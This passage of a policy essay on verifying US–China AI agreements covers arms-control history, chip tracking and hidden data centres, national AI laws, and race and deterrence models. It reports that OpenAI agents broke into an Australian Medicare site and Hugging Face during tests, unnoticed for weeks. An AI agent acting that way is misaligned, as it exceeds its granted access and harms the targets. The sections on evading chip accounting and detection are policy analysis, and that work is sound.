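Governments also disagree about g. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, a government would gain nothing by building one, and a well-informed government would keep its promise without inspection. But it would also have to trust that its rivals had reached the same conclusion. Trump talks about AI as a race that his country is winning, which suggests that he thinks g is high. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares such situations to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but don't, because neither can rely on the other.

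Agreements to warn of accidents are much easier to maintain without inspection. A government that hides an accident avoids some embarrassment and protects a few technical secrets, but it gains no lasting advantage, and the damage may reveal the accident anyway. A government that never receives the warning is no worse off than if nobody had promised one. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing can therefore work with little or no inspection, if companies report accidents to their own governments.

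### The American plan of 1946

The United States once proposed a global authority stronger than anything governments are now suggesting for AI. In early 1946, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, and license peaceful uses. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the committee doubted that inspection and policing would be enough. It preferred to control uranium, because nobody could build a bomb without it, however much they knew, and experts then thought the ore was rare.

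President Harry Truman gave the plan to the elder statesman Bernard Baruch to present at the UN. In his speech, which the American Institute in Taiwan has republished, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and wanted no country to be able to veto it. He was trying to raise L in the calculation for the great powers, which could otherwise veto their own punishment. Under the plan, the United States would start to destroy its own bombs only once the controls were working.

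The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, disarmament before control. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

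Soviet leaders disliked the Baruch Plan's provisions for Western inspectors and for penalties they could not block. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, recounts that they also saw the plan as a scheme to preserve the American nuclear monopoly. But Soviet archives suggest that inspection was not the main obstacle. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies. He had already begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes his negotiator, Andrei Gromyko, as saying decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that Truman would not either. If Gromyko was right, a better inspection scheme would not have saved the plan.

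Any deal on superintelligence would revive the dispute over who should go first. China would be wary of opening its data centres to inspection while the United States kept its lead, and the United States would be wary of slowing down before it could inspect them. The 1946 plan also depended on uranium being scarce enough for one body to own all the mines, but by the 1950s prospectors had found plenty. Most plans for AI similarly depend on only a small number of factories making advanced chips.

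### Inspectors in Iraq, and a treaty without any

The IAEA began work in 1957 with a more modest task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts, seal containers and install cameras to make sure none of it goes missing.

Iraq showed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. Through the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile Iraqi scientists, some of them in other buildings at the same centre, were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. The IAEA discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors almost anywhere.

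In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities, including research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline it, though declining attracts attention.

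The International Atomic Energy Agency has been better at establishing facts than at changing what governments do. In 1992 its chemists analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors were right when they reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

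The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty, but at about the same time it was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation. The doubts lasted until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992. In the calculation, p therefore has to mean the chance that others can prove a violation well enough to act, because a suspicion that the accused can plausibly deny counts for much less.

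The Biological Weapons Convention has not failed everywhere. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, largely because its leaders thought them of little military use. A government's promise to give up something it has almost no use for needs little checking. But the Soviet Union's violation of the convention is the closer match for superintelligence, because Soviet commanders thought the weapons valuable and could hide the work inside ordinary-looking laboratories.

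In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention that negotiators had spent years on. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could raise the same objections to inspection today. Trump's 2025 offer to build an AI system for checking compliance with the convention suggests that he, at least, sees the lack of verification as a problem.

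### How two rivals checked each other

The Cold War arms treaties between Washington and Moscow matter most for the American position, because the two governments verified them without a global body. Under SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The negotiators limited missile launchers, even though warheads mattered more, because satellite images could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried.

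Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went much further in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a rocket plant at Magna, Utah. Both groups watched what left the gates. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each per year.

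The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used joint commissions to argue over suspected violations, and each decided for itself how to respond. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that was banned by the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union defended the radar for years, then admitted the breach in 1989 and took it down. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, whose inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026.

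Verification therefore does not require a global authority. An agreement that let American and Chinese officials inspect each other's data centres would not create the kind of "global regulator" that Kratsios rejected at the Security Council, and no third country would have a vote. The United States would have to give up some secrecy, as it did when it allowed missile inspections in Utah. The missile treaties would also be hard to copy exactly, because missiles are large and belong to governments, while most AI chips belong to private companies, which use the same chips for weather forecasts and chatbots. China has never had an inspection treaty with the United States, though it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

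### What governments could check today

Researchers have studied for several years how rivals might verify an agreement on AI. Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which would take five years of serious effort. They conclude that rules about what data centres compute are unverifiable today but would be verifiable after those five years. Rules for weapons that use AI rank lowest, with "very limited" verifiability now and "limited" later. The understanding about humans in military decisions that Bessent announced in Shenzhen is close to that category, so neither government could tell whether the other was keeping it.

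Counting chips is the easiest task. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

Governments could also locate chips from a distance. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, allowing for the round trip. Someone could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by extracting its secret key and having another machine reply for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that setting up such a system and running it for several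 years would cost less than $1 million.

Power use is a less precise sign of AI training. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large, steady load, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and computers running climate models also produce one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no published study measures how often power data would raise a false alarm about AI training.

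Governments can already require companies to report their training runs, as the EU does for the largest models, but so far governments have no independent technical way to check what the companies report. Software that monitors power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but in data centres whose operators were not trying to fool it.

To check the reports, inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The company's records account for 7 million of them, or 97%, and inspectors confirm this by re-running samples of the work. The remaining 200,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10²³ operations at full speed. That is below the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty, but two such months would exceed it, so accounting for 97% of a data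 centre's time is not enough to enforce a limit that low.

They would also have to do this without learning the company's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together, where software could compare the real records with encoded fingerprints taken earlier and report only whether they match. Nobody yet knows how to keep such a place secure against two intelligence services. Chips could instead count their own operations, but that would take between 18 months and four years to develop, by one estimate, and another four years to spread widely enough. Devices attached to the cables between existing chips might be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce them in as little as several months, while Scher and Thiergart expect one leading design to take up to two years to be ready to fit to existing chips.

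In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that cheats could probably get around both the chip features and the attached devices until research has gone much further. They consider whistleblower rewards, staff interviews and ordinary spying, which need no new technology, the most ready for use. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They would probably work better against American companies than Chinese ones, since an engineer in China who reported a state project to foreigners would risk a long prison sentence.

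A rule about what a model can do would be even harder to verify than a rule about how much computation went into it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification says that models are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors could therefore confirm that they had the right model without knowing how dangerous it was.

### Hidden sites and small experiments

These checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders could find most data centres with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to conceal them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

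The table combines their findings with the time each site would need, at full speed, to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft and the cap of 10²⁷ that Aguirre proposes for everyone. Real training runs would take two or three times as long.

| Chips at the site | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual; it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | More than 300 years |
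| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same on a much larger scale | 3 hours | 4 months |

Under the higher limit, anyone trying to cheat quickly would need about 100,000 chips at one site, or several large sites working together. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that large would be hard to hide, though they cannot rule out that it could be done. Under the lower limit, the chips needed would fit in a shipping container. A high limit will also become inadequate over time. If the computation needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as MIRI assumes, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

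Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But they leave out legal and political obstacles, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory they need, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. Chips already sold are harder to track. Public records link 15.7 million of about 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search. Inspectors may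 later have to look for every chip that factories ship before a register exists.

Research into better algorithms is even harder to detect. About half of the new techniques in two leading models of 2024 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, according to an analysis that Scher (2026) cites in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, which makes them easier to notice. Scher expects a legal ban to deter most of them, and guesses that research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He adds that AI systems may soon do much of this research, and they are easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

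### Who would do the checking

Better instruments won't help if no government is willing to make an accusation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has done so in nearly 30 years. A proposal for an AI treaty published by Uppsala University (2026) attributes this reluctance to violators' powerful protectors. Under the proposal, an unusual pattern in data on power use or chip sales would automatically trigger an inspection. That would matter more in a treaty with many weak members than between the United States and China, which can accuse each other without anyone's protection.

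Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an agreement on AI needs an international institution. They say institutions are most useful when three or more countries have to follow a complicated procedure together. A joint commission like those of the Cold War might be enough for two countries.

IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could test a chip count at one data centre in each country, without agreeing to limit anything, to see how much the count revealed. The Trump administration could do this without giving any authority to the UN, but it would have to let Chinese officials into an American data centre and persuade the company that owns it to allow the visit.

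## Whether national law and a technological lead are enough

Governments would need inspectors and shared limits less if national laws could deal with the dangers of AI or the leading country could keep everyone safe. American officials believe that each country can regulate AI for its own people and that the world is better off with the United States ahead. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 test the first belief, and estimates of the American lead test the second.

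### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI test, and it took both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

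The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave parliament in November.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Apparently nobody; OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by the end of this period |
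| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI, but not Australia |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not know |

OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September without mentioning the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that others in the company knew by the time of the meeting but Altman did not, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon said the company had waited in order to establish more of the facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, as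 Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

A law requiring companies to report breaches promptly would have shortened only the 29-day reporting delay. The longest delay came before anyone noticed the breach, and OpenAI could have shortened it by monitoring its agents more closely during tests. The Australian government could have avoided most of the last nine days of delay by handling its mail better.

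Kwon apologized to the inquiry in October. OpenAI promised to notify any future victims immediately, to monitor models more closely during training and to review its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator and penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

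The new offence could avoid the need to find a person with a guilty state of mind. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, expects that need to make such prosecutions very difficult, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. In November the federal police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened an investigation.

### The Hugging Face breach

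OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

The Hugging Face breach is weaker evidence about cross-border harm, because The Straits Times describes Hugging Face as a US technology firm. American police and courts could deal with both companies without help from abroad, so the case mainly tests whether the United States can control its own developers. OpenAI took its first remedies voluntarily. It paused some training for two weeks and searched its records for similar incidents, which is how it found the Medicare breach. By October it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September.

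### What American law requires

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, but Trump told reporters, "I think it's morally binding" (Roll Call, *Press Gaggle*, 2026).

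Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The four-page policy framework the administration published in March places no duties on companies, and federal experts test new models only under voluntary agreements, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

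The states impose the binding duties. California's law on incident reports also makes large developers publish their safety plans. But it defines a critical incident mainly by deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare breach even to California. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

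The White House has tried to hold such laws back. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. These efforts weaken Kratsios's assurance to the UN that Americans' own representatives would make the rules, since state legislators are also elected.

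The administration can reply that Congress should write one standard for the whole country. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that if each state defines AI products differently, small companies may struggle to comply and could withdraw from some states. But the same argument supports common international rules, because companies also have to comply with the laws of many countries.

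The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

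The original version would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in the same areas. After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) dates her proposal to November 19. Obernolte has not yet agreed to her changes, so the bill may lose its Republican sponsor.

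| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who must receive incident reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | In force | A state office | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A state office | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, being rewritten | Federal government | No final text yet |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Commerce Department | 7 days |
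| Australia's planned law | Bill due in 2027 | Australian government | "Rapidly" |

Other members of Congress have different priorities. Bills from Trahan and from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers or operators. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence, but its criteria for superintelligence include breaking into secured systems and continuing to run after a person tries to shut it down. A model could meet those criteria and still fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

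Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. A law that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely, but several of these bills have Republican support, so he might sign one.

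### Two readings of the breaches

One can read the Medicare breach as a failure of national law that better national law can fix. Australia started drafting its own rules without a treaty. OpenAI has an incentive to obey them, because it has customers in Australia and has agreed to use a large data centre planned there. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report breaches. Congress could go further, without any other government's permission, and require American developers to notify foreign victims directly.

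The other reading is that only common rules can close the gap. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that when national rules diverge, governments and companies find it harder to agree on who is responsible for harm across borders. He wants the UN to coordinate. His examples are medical software that misdiagnoses patients and automated decisions about asylum seekers, but agents that escape control raise the same difficulty. Australia can penalize OpenAI because the company wants to do business there. A small country whose market OpenAI could give up would have less influence over it, and Australia would have little influence over a foreign laboratory that does no business there.

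The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, which is a stronger argument for common rules than the delay in reporting it. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its own systems, and the United States is best placed to supervise such tests. Australia can threaten penalties afterwards, but it cannot easily send an official to a test in California.

Even so, the two breaches do not make a case for a global regulator. A treaty that each state enforces itself could require governments to make developers monitor their agents and warn foreign victims within a fixed time. The United States could achieve much of this alone by passing a law with the same requirements, but no bill in the table clearly contains them. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, OpenAI would have had to report a reportable incident it discovered on August 12 to the Commerce Department by August 19, which was 22 days before Australia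 received the email. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes sharing such reports with US intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but mentions no duty to tell a foreign government. The incident channel with Beijing would not help either, because Australia is not part of it.

### How long the American lead is

The case for relying on a technological lead is that, if the United States is ahead, it can set the standards, keep dangerous abilities from its rivals and take more care. The last benefit depends on how much time the lead provides, which the available measures show only indirectly.

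The American lead looks largest in computing power, where the United States has about five times China's share of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. That ratio does not show how much better American models are or how many months ahead, partly because a country can use its computing power to serve customers instead of training better models.

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Researchers make such estimates by giving different models the same tests and checking how long ago the best system reached the score that a trailing model gets now.

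Neither figure directly measures the gap between the United States and China. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish them too. Some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed, which would make China's real lag shorter than estimated. American companies also have unreleased models, like the one that entered the Medicare portal, which would make the lag longer. If American companies held back new models for safety testing, the measured lag would shrink even though China had not caught up. The lag in cyber skills may also differ from the lag in designing medicines or doing AI research.

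A direct comparison by Epoch in January 2026 estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This estimate, too, covers only public models.

### What a few months can buy

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei asks for an "extra year or two" of slower progress. If the United States reaches a given level of capability 12 months later than planned while its rival stays on schedule, a four-month US lead becomes an eight-month lag.

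| Lead at the start | After a 12-month delay | After a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rival ahead by 8 months | Rival ahead by 20 months |
| 7 months | Rival ahead by 5 months | Rival ahead by 17 months |
| 14 months | US ahead by 2 months | Rival ahead by 10 months |

Slowing down gently does not change this. At half speed, a country with a four-month lead stays ahead for eight months, but it makes only four months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains only four months. To gain the full year without falling behind, the United States would need its rival to slow by at least eight months too, and to gain two years, by at least 20 months.

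The calculation assumes that the rival can keep going at the same speed with no one ahead to copy. That may be too pessimistic, because copying a method is easier than inventing one, so Chinese companies might slow down as they reached the frontier. How much they would slow is uncertain, and a government that relied on a slowdown would be taking a large risk.

Washington could also use export controls to try to slow China without its agreement. Today's lag already reflects current controls, so new ones would have to add another eight months. American policy has been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Members of Congress now want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips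 to China.

The lead also belongs to private companies. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the frontier laboratories as powerful geopolitical actors in their own right, and warns that governments understand the technology less well than the laboratories do. The government cannot give up part of the lead to improve safety unless it can make American companies slow down. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would give the Commerce Secretary some power to do this in an emergency. Staying ahead of China also does not prevent accidents at home. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal came from one of the leading American companies.

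### The racing argument

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Care slows the team down, so its score is its capability minus its care. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's care.

The result depends on the teams' hostility toward each other, e. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

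Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses care s, the rival can overtake only by choosing care slightly below s − d, which also gives it a slightly less than s − d chance of succeeding safely. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, and the rival values that success at 1 − e, compared with 1 for its own. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − d is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader can choose care of d/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken, and the remaining risk is 1 − d/e, or zero if d is at least e.

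If taking every precaution would take a year, a four-month lead covers a third of that time, so d is one third. With full hostility, the risk of disaster is then 67%. Either doubling the lead to eight months or halving the hostility would alone reduce the risk to 33%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

The model partly supports American officials, since a longer lead makes the race safer. But this holds only if the leader uses the lead to be more careful, and reducing hostility can bring the same benefit. If export controls doubled the American lead but also doubled the hostility between the United States and China, the risk would not change. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason for caution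 about exchanges in which Washington and Beijing reveal how advanced their AI systems are, though not about sharing methods for making those systems safer.

The main reply is that AI models may improve gradually, with no one system giving its owner lasting control. In that case, a country loses little by being a few months behind and has less reason to cut precautions. Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, because few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. This reply is plausible for today's products, but it also weakens the case for relying on a lead, because a country would gain little from being four months ahead if it would lose little by being behind.

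### The deterrence argument

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would act to stop a country from gaining a decisive lead. A government that feared another country would dominate it with superintelligence, or lose control of the technology, could sabotage the project. It might start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Because every major power would face this threat, each would hesitate to seek dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

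Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a growing lead does not by itself make the United States safer, because a large enough lead would give China a reason to attack. They still want the United States to stay competitive, protect its chip supply and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They think deterrence could hold back the most reckless projects even before there is a treaty.

The main objection to sabotage is that a government would have to recognize a dangerous project in time. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually, and the last step towards superintelligence might look like any other training run. OpenAI apparently needed 54 days to find out what one of its own agents had done, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Sabotage would not help if the government acted too late, and acting on a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers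 over an ordinary commercial model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing that danger by making it clear which projects would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. The United States and China would therefore need some of the same verification tools that a treaty would require. A government that could see into its rival's data centres well enough to know when to attack could also check whether the rival was keeping to an agreed limit.
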